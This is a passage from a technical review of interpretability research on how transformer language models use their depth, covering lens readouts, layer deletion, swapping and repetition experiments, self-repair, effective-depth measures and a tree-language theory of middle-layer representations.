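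The first third of Claude may lack this kind of content, or the Jacobian lens may fail to read it. *R-Lens*, a later study of open models, gives evidence that the lens misses some of it. Its version of the lens treats some terms as constants when passing derivatives backwards through the network, so that errors build up less. In a question about the country where sushi originated, this version showed "Japan" at the word "sushi" by layer 2, compared with layer 14 for the Jacobian lens. In a question about Michael Jordan's sport, it showed "basketball" at the word "Jordan" at layer 4 instead of layer 20. It had no such advantage in the smallest models.

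These early concepts also affect the answers. *R-Lens* reports an experiment on 30 two-step questions that removed the intermediate concept's direction from the first half of the layers. Removing the new lens's direction reduced accuracy more than removing the Jacobian lens's direction in every model except two smaller mixture-of-experts models. In Qwen 3.6 27B, the new lens also gave two or three CKA bands instead of the Jacobian lens's four or five. The number of apparent stages therefore depends partly on how the derivatives are calculated, and the place where the workspace seems to begin probably does too.

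The early readouts of "Japan" and "basketball" fit the experiments on GPT-2 XL, where MLP blocks look up facts at the subject well before they are used at the last token. They suggest that part of the computation for a two-step question happens before the band identified in Claude. They do not cast doubt on the order of steps in the arithmetic example, because the edits based on average activations, which do not use a lens, placed the results at the same depths.

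## Deleting, swapping and repeating layers

The experiments on Claude changed chosen directions within the activations. A cruder method is to delete a layer, swap two layers or run some layers twice, with no further training. Deleting a single middle layer usually harms performance less than deleting a layer elsewhere, which is surprising if the middle layers do the main computation. But the model may still depend on most of its middle layers, and experiments that remove a whole band of layers suggest that it does.

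### Losing one layer

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024, revised 2025), Lad, Lee and colleagues studied 16 decoders with up to 6.9 billion parameters from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5). To delete layer $\ell$, they set its addition $F_\ell(h_\ell)$ to zero. To swap two adjacent layers, they ran the later one first. They made each change at every depth and compared the model's next-token predictions with those of the intact model.

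The altered models typically kept 72–95% of their original top predictions, but changes at either end of the network did much more damage. Deleting or swapping the first layer ruined every model's predictions, spreading the probability over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, though the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. Swapping middle layers did less harm than deleting them.

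The two changes test different things. If $h$ is the vector that enters layers 1 and 2, the normal and swapped outputs are

$$h + F_1(h) + F_2\big(h + F_1(h)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad h + F_2(h) + F_1\big(h + F_2(h)\big).$$

Swapping two neighbouring layers does not change their combined output if neither layer's addition depends on the other's. A harmless swap therefore suggests that the two layers work largely independently, though each could still add something vital.

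In a 2023 test by Belrose and colleagues, deleting any layer except the first barely increased the prediction error. Lad and colleagues treat the first layer as an extension of the embedding that depends only on the current token, although its attention block can also read the embeddings of earlier tokens. All the later layers learned to work with the first layer's output, so deleting it gives them inputs unlike anything in their training. Some of the damage from deleting layers at either end may come from this mismatch, so it may not measure how much computation happens there.

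The pattern also appears in a model that processes sound. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) skipped one layer at a time in the 48-layer language model inside Qwen3-Omni, which answered questions about 40 audio clips. Skipping the first layer lowered accuracy by 65 points, while skipping any interior layer lowered it by at most 10. Ten points is only four clips, so the differences between interior layers could easily be noise.

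Fan and colleagues also examined which ability each deletion broke, using one audio clip about the Kennedy assassination. The logit lens stopped showing "assassination" at the audio tokens only when they skipped one of the first two layers. The output broke only when they skipped the last layer. The answer, "Dallas", still appeared in the lens whichever single layer they skipped.

### Four proposed stages

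Lad and colleagues combine their results with other measurements to propose four stages. In the first, detokenization, the model joins fragments of words and names into units. Attention in early layers concentrates on the nearest tokens, and this bias fades with depth. In Pythia 2.8B, one head in layer 2 moves information from the earlier fragments of words such as "refurbishments" to the last fragment.

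The next stage is feature engineering, in which the model computes properties such as the sense of a word. Lad and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a word like "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. The probes were most accurate in the middle layers, where the logit lens did not yet show a confident prediction.

From about halfway through the model, many neurons jointly promote likely next tokens, which Lad and colleagues call prediction ensembling. To find these neurons, they multiplied the unembedding $W_U$ by each MLP neuron's output weights, which gives the neuron's direct effect on every logit. A "prediction neuron" strongly raises a few logits, and a "suppression neuron" strongly lowers a few. Prediction neurons appear around the midpoint and are most common at about 85% of the depth. Probes trained to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing" did better with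 groups of prediction neurons than with single neurons.

In the last few layers, suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons and the MLP blocks make larger additions. Lad and colleagues call this stage residual sharpening, because they think it removes features the model no longer needs and rules out unlikely tokens.

The boundary between the second and third stages is the least certain. It depends on the logit lens and on each neuron's direct effect on the logits, and neither measure would detect a mid-depth neuron that promotes a token through later layers. The deletion experiments also don't separate these two stages, since deleting a layer from either one does little harm. Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries as approximate and allow for several stages within one layer.

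### From one layer to a whole band

Suppose that ten layers each add one unit of evidence for the right answer, and that the model needs five units to choose it. Deleting any one layer leaves nine units, so the answer does not change, and an experimenter who tested the layers one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. Deleting six layers leaves four units, and the model fails, which would not happen if the layers were idle. Distinguishing redundant layers from idle ones therefore requires deleting several at once.

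In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed blocks of layers from seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. For each block size, they chose the block with the smallest angle between its input and output at the last token. This usually selected deep layers, though not the very last. A small amount of fine-tuning then repaired the mismatch where the block had been removed.

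As Gromov and colleagues removed layers, accuracy on MMLU barely changed at first, then dropped abruptly to chance. The drop came after they had removed about 20% of the layers in the Qwen models, 25% in Phi-2, 35% in Mistral 7B and 45–55% in the Llama 2 models. With fine-tuning after the deletions, prediction error on ordinary text rose gradually, even at the point where MMLU accuracy collapsed. The ten-layer example would suggest this pattern, since each deletion removes some evidence but a multiple-choice score doesn't drop until the evidence falls below a threshold. The match is imperfect, because without fine-tuning the prediction error also jumped at about the same point.

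In Llama 2 70B, however, accuracy on GSM8K and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell with any amount of pruning. Small errors can accumulate in the long written solutions that GSM8K requires. If a damaged model agreed with the original on 95% of tokens, independently at each one, it would exactly reproduce a 50-token solution only about 8% of the time. But length alone probably does not explain the damage, because MMLU accuracy stayed flat even when the model had to write out its reasoning first. Gromov and colleagues suggest that deep layers matter less for stored knowledge than for reasoning. Removing the J-space from Claude also nearly eliminated two-step reasoning while sparing performance on multiple-choice questions.

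Gromov and colleagues mostly removed deep layers. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, removed a band centred on the middle of the network and widened it step by step, without fine-tuning. The scores of Llama 2 7B fell gradually as the band grew. The 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions followed a similar curve when Sun and colleagues measured the band as a share of total depth. They then kept the band and changed how it ran:

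- Running its layers in random or reverse order did less damage than removing them.
- Running them in parallel, so that each received the same input, and averaging their outputs also did less damage than removing them, except on mathematics.
- Replacing each of them with a copy of the centre layer did far more damage than removing them.

A model does better with its middle layers in the wrong order than without them, so these layers do useful computation. Replacing the other middle layers with copies of the centre layer is much more harmful than removing them, even though the model loses their computation either way. The damage therefore does not depend only on how much computation is lost. Sun and colleagues found that repeated additions from the centre layer pushed the activations away from those of the intact model.

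Scores on GSM8K and on ARC, a set of science exam questions, fell most steeply under most of these changes. With a few of its middle layers running in parallel, Llama 2 7B set up the right multiplications for a shopping bill but calculated 16.50 × 3 as 50.50 and 42 × 3 as 142, instead of 49.50 and 126. This fits the idea that arithmetic needs the middle layers to run in sequence, though it is only one example.

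Both studies found large losses in mathematics performance, but the broader claim about reasoning depends on how researchers classify the tests. Gromov and colleagues count HellaSwag as a reasoning task that any pruning harms, whereas Sun and colleagues count it as a task that depends mainly on meaning and is less sensitive to layer order. Tolerance for reordering also varies between models. Mistral 7B behaved much like Llama 2 7B, but Pythia-6.9B was less robust.

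### Later layers that compensate

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that some of the remaining layers change what they add, whereas the ten-layer example assumes that they don't. They gave factual prompts to a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and measured the importance of each attention and MLP block in two ways. The direct effect is what the block's output, read with the unembedding, adds to the logit of the model's top token. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they replace the block's output with its output from another prompt and let the later layers respond.

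For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because removing a block may also disrupt later ones. In one case, McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of the attention block in layer 18. The attention block in layer 20 then raised the top token's logit by more than before, and later MLP blocks, which normally lower that logit, lowered it by less.

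Suppose, for example, that an attention block adds 3 to the right answer's logit. When the block is deleted, a later attention block adds 1.5 more than usual and the MLP blocks subtract 0.5 less. The logit falls by only 1, so the deletion makes the block seem a third as important as it was in the intact model.

This self-repair appeared even though the model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages it to develop backups. The compensation was only partial on average, and it depends on the later blocks being present. Deleting a whole band may remove a block along with its backups, which is another reason a band can matter much more than its layers seem to individually.

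### Running a block twice

If the middle layers gradually refine an answer, running some of them twice might improve it. Ng (2026) tested this in *LLM Neuroanatomy* on the 80-layer Qwen2-72B. A configuration $(i, j)$ runs layers 0 to $j-1$, then returns to layer $i$ and continues to the end, so layers $i$ to $j-1$ run twice. This gives 3,240 possible blocks (80 × 81/2), plus the original model.

Ng scored each version on two short tests. One had 16 arithmetic questions, such as finding the cube root of a 14-digit number, which the model had to answer without writing out any steps. Nearly correct answers earned partial credit. The other used social scenarios from EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence in which the model estimates, on a scale of 0 to 100, how strongly a person would feel certain emotions.

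The best version repeated layers 45 to 51, at relative depths of about .56 to .64. Ng applied the same change to a fine-tuned version of Qwen2-72B, which then reached first place on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. Scores rose on five of the six benchmarks, including by 17.7% on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, and by 8.2% on difficult mathematics, but fell by 2.1% on following instructions. These percentages are relative to the original scores, so the MuSR score rose from about 20.1 to 23.7. The average over all six benchmarks rose by only about 1.1 points.

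Ng had not used these benchmarks to choose the block, so the improvement cannot come from overfitting to them. But the result covers one block in one model, and the leaderboard scores include no comparison with other repeated blocks.

Ng's second post, *LLM Neuroanatomy II* (2026), describes a larger search on the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B. It used 16 mathematics questions and 16 social scenarios to test every single block, combinations of several blocks, and single layers run up to eight times. A statistical model trained on the results then ranked two million further configurations. Ng retested 397 of the most promising configurations on 120 mathematics questions and 139 social scenarios. Four offered the best trade-off between improvement and extra layers:

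| Layers run twice | Extra layers (%) | Gain in mathematics score | Gain in emotional-intelligence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 1.6 | .018 | .095 |
| 31–33 | 4.7 | .021 | .097 |
| 30–34 | 7.8 | .028 | .098 |
| 26–33 | 12.5 | .028 | .101 |

For comparison, the unmodified model scored about .88 in mathematics and .74 in emotional intelligence on the smaller sets.

Ng interprets the results as evidence for circuits, groups of middle layers that perform a complete operation and have to run as a whole. The table gives little support for this, because repeating layer 33 alone produced 94% of the largest gain in emotional intelligence.

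The small search sets also exaggerated the benefits. On them, the best single block, layers 24 to 34, gained .210 across the two tests combined. On the larger sets, the best configuration in the table gained .129. The 11-layer block must have gained no more than that, because otherwise the table would include it.

The remaining gains are probably still too high, because Ng used the same 259 questions to choose the winners from the 397 configurations and to measure their gains. If no configuration had any real effect, and the measured gains had independent random errors with a standard deviation of .01, the best configuration would still appear to gain about .03. That would be enough to explain all the mathematics gains in the table. The gains in emotional intelligence are harder to explain this way, since they would require an error more than three times as large. Testing the winners on new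 questions would give an unbiased estimate.

### Four texts and six curves

To explain why the middle layers benefit from repetition, Ng compared Qwen3.5-27B's internal representations of four texts: a sentence about photosynthesis and a line of verse about the moon, each in English and Chinese. The raw cosine similarity of all six pairs began at .4 to .6 and rose to nearly 1 by about layer 5. Averaged over the layers, it was .920 for translations, .882 for different texts in the same language and .835 for texts that differed in both content and language.

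Ng then centred the four vectors at each layer. After centring, texts in the same language were more similar in layers 0 to 5, and translations were much more similar from about layer 10 to layer 50. The similarity between translations fell sharply in about the last ten layers. Ng calls these regions encoding, reasoning and decoding, and reports that the blocks worth repeating lie in the reasoning region.

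As the centred similarity between translations rose, the similarity between different texts in the same language fell. Ng takes this as a sign that the model actively separates content from language. With only four texts, however, centring makes it almost inevitable. The centred vectors $c_1, \dots, c_4$ must sum to zero, so

$$0 = \Big\|\sum_i c_i\Big\|^2 = \sum_i \|c_i\|^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} c_i \cdot c_j.$$

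If the four vectors have equal length, the six cosines must sum to −2. So as the cosines of the two translation pairs approach 1, the average of the other four must approach −1, regardless of what the model computes.

Four texts are also too few to show how much the curves vary, and the two contents differ in genre as well as topic. Shao and colleagues' larger comparison gives better support for the general pattern. Ng argues that a model can loop back without much harm where a block's input and output are similar. This could explain why the model still works with a repeated block, but not why a second pass would improve its answers.

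### Other tests of repetition

Two peer-reviewed studies had already tried repeating layers. Sun and colleagues ran layers of Llama 2 7B two or three times and never exceeded the original model's performance. Lad and colleagues took blocks of five layers and ran each layer twice (5, 5, 6, 6 and so on). Benchmark scores improved when the repeated layers were 80–90% of the way through the network, probably because the predictions became sharper. Ng's best blocks were much earlier, and repeating almost any of the last 20 layers of Qwen2-72B made the model worse. These results differ on where repetition helps, but they do not contradict one another, because the models and the patterns of repetition also differed.

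Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, first followed up Ng's result with a scan of the 36-layer Qwen3-8B. Repeating a block around layers 18 to 22 raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions from six subjects. Accuracy collapsed when they skipped or repeated a block with layers on both sides of layer 6. Skipping layers after about layer 25 had little effect.

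In their main study, Westerhoff and colleagues allowed a different sequence of layers for each question. Li and colleagues had introduced this approach earlier in 2026, calling each sequence a program. A program can skip or repeat blocks of up to four layers. The search for programs covered six models and 10,000 mathematics problems at five levels of difficulty. On the easiest problems, Qwen3-8B normally answered 48% correctly, but the search found at least one program that gave the right answer for 88.5% of them.

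The search checks every attempt against the known answer, so that figure is not the accuracy of a usable method. If each of 100 altered models had an independent 1% chance of answering a question correctly, at least one would succeed 63% of the time. When Westerhoff and colleagues chose one program for all questions at a given level, it clearly helped only Qwen3-32B. That model improved because it then gave its answer before reaching the 50-token limit, not because it reasoned better.

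Some evidence suggests that the altered versions are more useful than random variation. Across models and levels, at least one of the five most successful programs was right on 43% of new questions, compared with 37% for five random samples from the unmodified model. But nobody has shown how to pick the right program in advance. Li and colleagues trained a small network, called a router, to do this and reported higher accuracy. Westerhoff and colleagues found that the gain came from programs correcting the format of answers, and that a single fixed program did better than the router. With a prompt that already produced the right format, the router always ranked the ordinary sequence of layers first.

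The programs also corrected nearly right answers about 1.5 times as often as unrelated wrong answers. Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that most programs slightly adjust an answer the model has nearly reached, without adding new reasoning.

The same could be true of Ng's gains on the two search tests. The arithmetic score gives partial credit for a nearly correct number and deducts credit for missing digits, while the model answers the social scenarios with ratings on a scale. A repeated block could raise both scores by making the numbers slightly more accurate. The MuSR result is harder to explain this way, but it comes from a single model. Showing that a second pass adds a step of reasoning would require questions that differ only in how many steps they need, and larger gains on those that need more.

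## What deeper models do with additional layers

A model trained with more layers can learn to use them, unlike a model that gains layers by repeating a block after training. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found that deeper models tended to score higher on benchmarks across 132 base models, even after controlling for width. A deeper model might use its additional layers for longer chains of reasoning, in which each step builds on the one before, or to do the same work as a shallower model in smaller steps. Their experiments favour the second explanation, and suggest that roughly the second half of the network mainly adjusts a prediction that the first half has prepared.

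### What each layer adds

Most of the experiments used ten GSM8K problems and the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, with checks on other Llama 3.1 models and on Qwen 3. Csordás and colleagues first compared the length of each layer's addition with the length of the residual stream that it enters:

$$r_\ell = \frac{\|F_\ell(h_\ell)\|}{\|h_\ell\|}.$$

The length of the vector each layer added, relative to the length of the residual stream, was fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again in the last few layers. Some decline is inevitable because the stream grows. If every layer added a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the earlier ones, the stream would have length 2 after four layers and length 8 after 64. Layer 5 would add half the stream's length, and layer 65 would add an eighth. This decline is smooth, so it cannot explain the sharp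 drop.

The direction of the additions changed at about the same depth. In much of the first half, a layer's addition had a negative cosine similarity with the stream, which suggests the layer was removing information. From the middle onward the similarity was positive, so the layers were mostly strengthening what was already there. This reading is rough because a layer that strengthens one feature while writing a new one also has a positive similarity, as Csordás and colleagues acknowledge.

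### Which layers build on which

To test whether layers build on one another, Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer $s$ and measured how much the addition of each later layer $\ell$ changed. If $\bar h_\ell$ is the stream that reaches layer $\ell$ after the skip, the disturbance is

$$D(s,\ell) = \frac{\|F_\ell(h_\ell) - F_\ell(\bar h_\ell)\|}{\|F_\ell(h_\ell)\|}.$$

The effect of skipping each layer was measured as the largest value over all tokens and prompts, since some layers may matter only rarely. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model strongly disturbed later layers, while skipping one in the second half disturbed them much less. But skipping a late layer affected the output about as much as skipping an early one, so the late layers seem to make important contributions largely independently of one another.

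In another version, the experimenters skipped the layer only for tokens up to a certain position and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping layers in the second half then had almost no effect, except for a few at the very top. The logit lens also began to approach the model's final prediction at about the depth where this effect faded. Csordás and colleagues therefore conclude that the second half mainly refines the prediction. Each late layer adjusts the scores for the next token, and this adjustment has little effect on what other layers compute and almost none on later tokens.

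The conclusion is convincing for most of what the late layers add, but $D$ could miss a small chain of reasoning. If 4% of the squared length of a layer's addition depends on an intermediate result, removing that part gives a $D$ of only .2 (the square root of .04), even when the answer depends on it entirely. The ordered results in Claude's arithmetic, which appeared in the last third of the network, also occupied only a small part of the activations.

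The halfway point does not hold for every model either. In the 64-layer Qwen 3 32B, early layers barely used one another's results from earlier tokens. The model began to combine information across tokens only at around layer 40, and most of that combining happened in a single layer.

### Do harder questions use more layers?

If a model solves a problem in successive steps, problems with more steps should need deeper layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer index weighted by each layer's effect $e_\ell$ on later tokens:

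$$d = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, e_\ell}{\sum_\ell e_\ell}.$$

The score did not rise with difficulty on MATH, a set of competition problems, or with the number of facts needed on MQuAKE, a set of multi-step questions. Each level of difficulty had 20 examples.

Csordás and colleagues also replaced individual token vectors with an uninformative average, one layer at a time, to see how long the model needed each token. In an arithmetic problem given to Llama 3.1 8B, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of the network. Numbers used in later steps mattered for no more layers than the others. The researchers take this as a sign that the model does not work through the steps in order. Another possible explanation is that the last token already had all the numbers by then, as it could in the sums that Mamidanna and colleagues studied with the same model. Erasing a number at its original position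 would then have no effect, even if the last token still had several steps to perform.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the analysis to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They defined effective depth, the point where a model stops building features and starts refining its prediction, in three ways:

- the layer where the cosine between a layer's addition and the stream turns from negative to positive
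- the layer where the divergence between the logit lens and the final prediction falls below half its maximum
- the layer where the overlap between the lens's top five tokens and the final top five first exceeds .3

The table gives the results for the instruction-tuned models on GSM8K, as a share of total depth.

| Model | Layers | Cosine | Divergence | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28 | .75 | .82 | .86 |
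| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28 | .75 | .93 | .96 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 48 | .69 | .88 | .96 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 64 | .73 | .92 | .95 |

Each measure changes little with model depth, which fits the idea that larger models stretch the same process over more layers. But the measures give different estimates of the share of layers left for refinement, about a quarter by the cosine and as few as 4% by the overlap. The logit lens may place the transition too late, because it can miss predictions in earlier layers. The measures can also be unstable. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the divergence measure gave an effective depth of 0.75 on HellaSwag and 0.07 on GSM8K.

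Hu and colleagues found no consistent increase in the depth of computation on harder tasks, which included problems from a high-school mathematics contest. They also found no consistent increase in models that DeepSeek had trained to write long chains of reasoning. They conclude that such models reason better because they write more, and that the computation behind each token is no deeper.

Both studies averaged over all the tokens in each answer, and most of those tokens are easy to predict however hard the problem is. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by using questions with one-token answers. In a short story, for example, Michael might have a son, John, who has a sister, Elizabeth. The model then has to complete "Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". There were 100 stories for each chain length, from 2 to 10 family relations.

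In most of the smaller models, the right answer began to appear in the logit lens at the same layer regardless of chain length. In several larger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Phi-4-Reasoning, it appeared several layers earlier for short chains. Activation patching showed that models generally began to move information between tokens earlier when the chain was longer, and used more layers to do it.

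The earlier answers are weak evidence of a shorter computation. Suppose the right answer needs a score of 6 to become the top token, and each layer from layer 10 onward adds 2 for a short chain and 1 for a long one. The answer will become the top token after three layers for the short chain and six for the long one, although the same layers contribute in both cases. The patching results do not have this problem, but Curth and colleagues had at most 30 examples for each combination of model and length.

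How a model uses its depth appears to depend more on training than on architecture. When Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on the family stories, the models used their depth more adaptively, especially when the training did not preserve their general language ability. Csordás and colleagues found that small transformers trained from scratch on arithmetic used deeper layers for later steps. The effect was larger when the models did not have to learn to predict the questions, which are mostly unpredictable. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on similar problems had only a marginal effect.

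The stories also show that late layers can replace a correct answer instead of refining it. On 10-relation stories, Phi-4-Reasoning's intermediate layers gave the right answer up to 50% of the time, but its final layer did so only 10% of the time, often predicting a blank to fill in instead. Curth and colleagues think this is partly because the model is suited to a different prompt format.

### The same steps in a deeper model

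Csordás and colleagues compared a shallow and a deep model directly by training linear maps from the activations of the 28-layer Qwen 2.5 1.5B to those of the 48-layer Qwen 2.5 14B. With one map for every pair of layers, this took 1,344 maps. If $h^{S}_m$ is the small model's vector at layer $m$, $h^{L}_\ell$ the large model's vector at layer $\ell$ and $f_{\ell m}$ the map between them, the error is

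$$E(\ell,m) = \frac{\|h^{L}_\ell - f_{\ell m}(h^{S}_m)\|}{\|h^{L}_\ell\|}.$$

The best matches between the two models' layers lay along a diagonal, so layer 24 of the large model would correspond roughly to layer 14 of the small one. This suggests that the large model did not use its 20 additional layers for new kinds of computation, since such layers should have no good match in the small model.

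A diagonal is partly to be expected between any two language models, since both start with the current token and end with the next one. It also shows only which layers match best, so a new computation in the large model could be part of the error that remains even for the best match. Csordás and colleagues tested only one pair of models and call for tests on more.

Smaller steps can still improve a prediction. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports that the prediction error of language models falls in inverse proportion to their depth, and suggests that many similar layers reduce the error by averaging. If $n$ layers make independent estimates, each with error variance $\sigma^2$, their average has variance

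$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{n},$$

so doubling the number of layers halves it. This would explain why deeper models perform better even if they do not reason in more steps, and why each additional layer helps less than the last. A follow-up, *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026), traces this ensemble-like behaviour to the nonlinearity of attention.

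### Early guesses

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) describe refinement as starting much earlier. They used the tuned lens on GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the lens's top predictions were among the ten most common tokens, such as "the" and "of". Those tokens made up only about a third of the final predictions, and later layers changed almost 80% of these early predictions.

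Gupta and colleagues call the early predictions statistical guesses by the model, but they could equally come from the lens. A tuned lens has a trained offset, so when a layer contains little information about the next token, the lens can minimise its error by predicting common words. Gupta and colleagues retrained the lens with far fewer updates for the most frequent token, and that token still dominated the early layers' predictions. They plausibly conclude that the predictions reflect how little information these layers contain, but this does not imply that the model itself first predicts "the" and later revises that prediction.

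The same problem affects their evidence that easy words need fewer layers. Determiners such as "the" reached the top of the lens's ranking at around layer 5 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, compared with about layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. If the lens predicts "the" by default, it will appear to find that answer early whenever it is correct. A bias toward common words cannot so easily explain the result for names of several tokens, where a model that has already written "New York" needs little further computation to produce "City". In Pythia-6.9B, the first token of three-token answers to factual questions appeared at around layer 27, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12.

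In an experiment that did not depend on the lens, Gupta and colleagues took the activation at the answer position of a sentiment question and inserted it into a multiple-choice question. Pythia-6.9B still answered with A, B, C or D when the activation was inserted in early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was inserted from about the middle onward. The activation therefore determined the kind of answer by about the middle layer, which leaves the choice between the options to the second half of the model.

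### Composition in the middle

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, argue that the middle layers combine information into abstract rules, while the outer layers mostly preserve it and pass it on. They studied three Qwen3 models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B.

Their main measure compares attention heads in pairs. On ten GSM8K problems, they recorded the length of each head's output at every generated token. They then estimated how well the two lengths at one token predict the two lengths at the next, and split this information into parts. A head's score is

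$$S(h) = S_{\text{comp}}(h) - S_{\text{pres}}(h),$$

where $S_{\text{comp}}$ counts information that is available only from both heads together and remains so at the next token, and $S_{\text{pres}}$ counts information that each head already carries alone. Both are averages over all the pairs that include the head. In Qwen3-8B, heads with high scores were concentrated in the middle layers.

This is indirect evidence of composition, because a head's outputs can have the same length but different content, as when it copies "7" at one token and "Paris" at the next. A similar analysis of the MLP blocks alone showed a gradual change with depth and no clear middle peak.

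Another test examined what information individual layers add. Zhang and colleagues gave the model word patterns such as ABBA, which could appear as "cat dog dog cat" or, in a separate vocabulary, as "oil pig pig oil". Each prompt had two complete examples of a pattern and the first three words of a third. They trained a linear probe to identify which of six patterns a prompt followed, using only what one layer adds. They then tested the probe on the other vocabulary. Guessing would give 17% accuracy. A probe that recognised only the three visible words would get 50%, because the six patterns form three pairs that differ only in the last word. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, where the identity of the visible word was also harder to recover. CKA between the two vocabularies rose at similar depths.

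So the middle layers add information that depends on the pattern and carries over to new words. Zhang and colleagues also found that the intrinsic dimension fell in these layers, whereas Cheng and colleagues found that it peaked there. The two results need not conflict, because Zhang and colleagues measured it over successive tokens of 50 written solutions rather than across unrelated passages.

Zhang and colleagues also skipped layers and measured $D$, as Csordás and colleagues had done. Skipping middle layers disturbed later layers the most, whether they skipped a layer throughout or only while the model processed the prompt. They then removed attention heads from Gemma 3 12B one after another. Accuracy on GSM8K fell fastest when they started with the highest-scoring heads, more slowly when they removed heads at random, and most slowly when they started with the lowest-scoring ones. Because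 the high-scoring heads cluster in the middle layers, this may show only that those layers matter. Removing random heads from the same layers would test whether the score predicts a head's importance better than its layer alone.

The two studies' findings agree more than their conclusions do. Both find that layers which write in new or opposing directions come before layers which reinforce the stream, and that later computation depends more on the earlier group. Zhang and colleagues' middle stage also overlaps with the first half of the network in Csordás and colleagues' study, because it begins well before the midpoint in Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B. The studies disagree about what counts as composition. Recognising that two sets of words follow the same pattern requires combining several tokens, and a model could do that with a fixed number of layers. Csordás and colleagues looked for a computation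 that gets deeper as a problem gets longer, which Zhang and colleagues did not test.

### A theory of the middle peak

*A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains why translations have the most similar representations in the middle layers. The title refers to the platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that models trained on different data converge on similar representations. To have data with a known structure, the team invented languages whose sentences are generated by a tree. A symbol at the top expands into two symbols, each of those expands into two more, and so on for four levels, which gives 16 tokens. Each level has 16 possible symbols, and each symbol can expand in four ways.

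Two languages share the rules for the upper levels but have different rules and symbols for the lower levels. A sentence and its translation therefore have the same upper tree, which stands in for meaning, but different words.

For such data, the best possible way to predict the next token is a known algorithm, belief propagation. It has two stages:

- Encoding works upward from the tokens seen so far. At each level, it computes how probable each hidden symbol is, given the symbols below it.
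- Decoding works downward along the branch that leads to the next token. At each level, it uses the result from the level above and the encoded information from neighbouring branches.

With $L$ levels, encoding takes $L-1$ steps and decoding takes $L$, for a total of $2L-1$. Four levels therefore take seven steps. Doshi and colleagues built a theoretical network that performs one step per layer and keeps the earlier results that decoding needs.

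To compare two languages at a given layer, they took $N$ translated pairs. For each sentence $n$, they found its nearest neighbour $j_A(n)$ among the activations for language A, and then looked up that neighbour's rank $r_B$ among the distances in language B. The information imbalance is

$$\Delta(A \to B) = \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r_B\big(n, j_A(n)\big).$$

The imbalance is close to 0 if the nearest neighbours are the same in both languages. If they are unrelated, the average rank is about $N/2$ and the imbalance is about 1.

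In the theoretical network, the representations of translations differ in the first layers, which hold language-specific symbols. They are most similar near the middle, where the network reaches the shared symbols, and differ again as decoding returns to the words of one language. The similarity is never perfect, because the network still carries lower-level information for decoding. Eight-layer transformers trained on the same data had a similar profile, as did pairs of transformers trained separately, one on each language. Peak similarity was lower when the two languages shared fewer levels.

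Deeper transformers trained on this data stretched the same profile over all their layers. Seven steps are enough to make the best possible prediction, so the additional layers cannot have added stages of inference that the task needed. This resembles the diagonal between the two Qwen models, but here the number of necessary steps is known. The comparison with real language models is weakest on this point, because they do improve with depth.

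A hierarchy alone does not guarantee a peak in the middle. In the main experiments, each language-specific branch of a training sentence had a 10% chance of being replaced by its translation, which mixed the two languages. Without this mixing, the transformers tended to use a shortcut that does all the decoding in one final step, and similarity peaked just before the end. The shortcut works only if every tree has the same shape. When the trees varied in shape, as they do in natural language, the transformers decoded in stages. In the theoretical network, Doshi and colleagues also made information fade by half at each step once it had been used, a rate they chose because it best matched the trained models.

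Applying the theory to natural language assumes that sentences have a hidden hierarchy, that translations share its upper levels and differ in the lower ones, and that a transformer stores the results of successive steps in successive layers in a form that a linear map can read. Real translations often change a sentence's structure as well as its words, so the division into levels will be less clean.

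If each layer adds more abstract information and carries the rest forward, then removing whatever a linear map can predict from the previous layer should make the representations of translated sentences more similar. Doshi and colleagues tested this prediction on Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B, using European Parliament sentences in English with their Romanian or Polish translations. Similarity increased in most layers of both models. This supports the idea that layers add content shared across languages to language-specific information. It is weaker evidence about the algorithm, because other ways of building up shared content could have the same effect.

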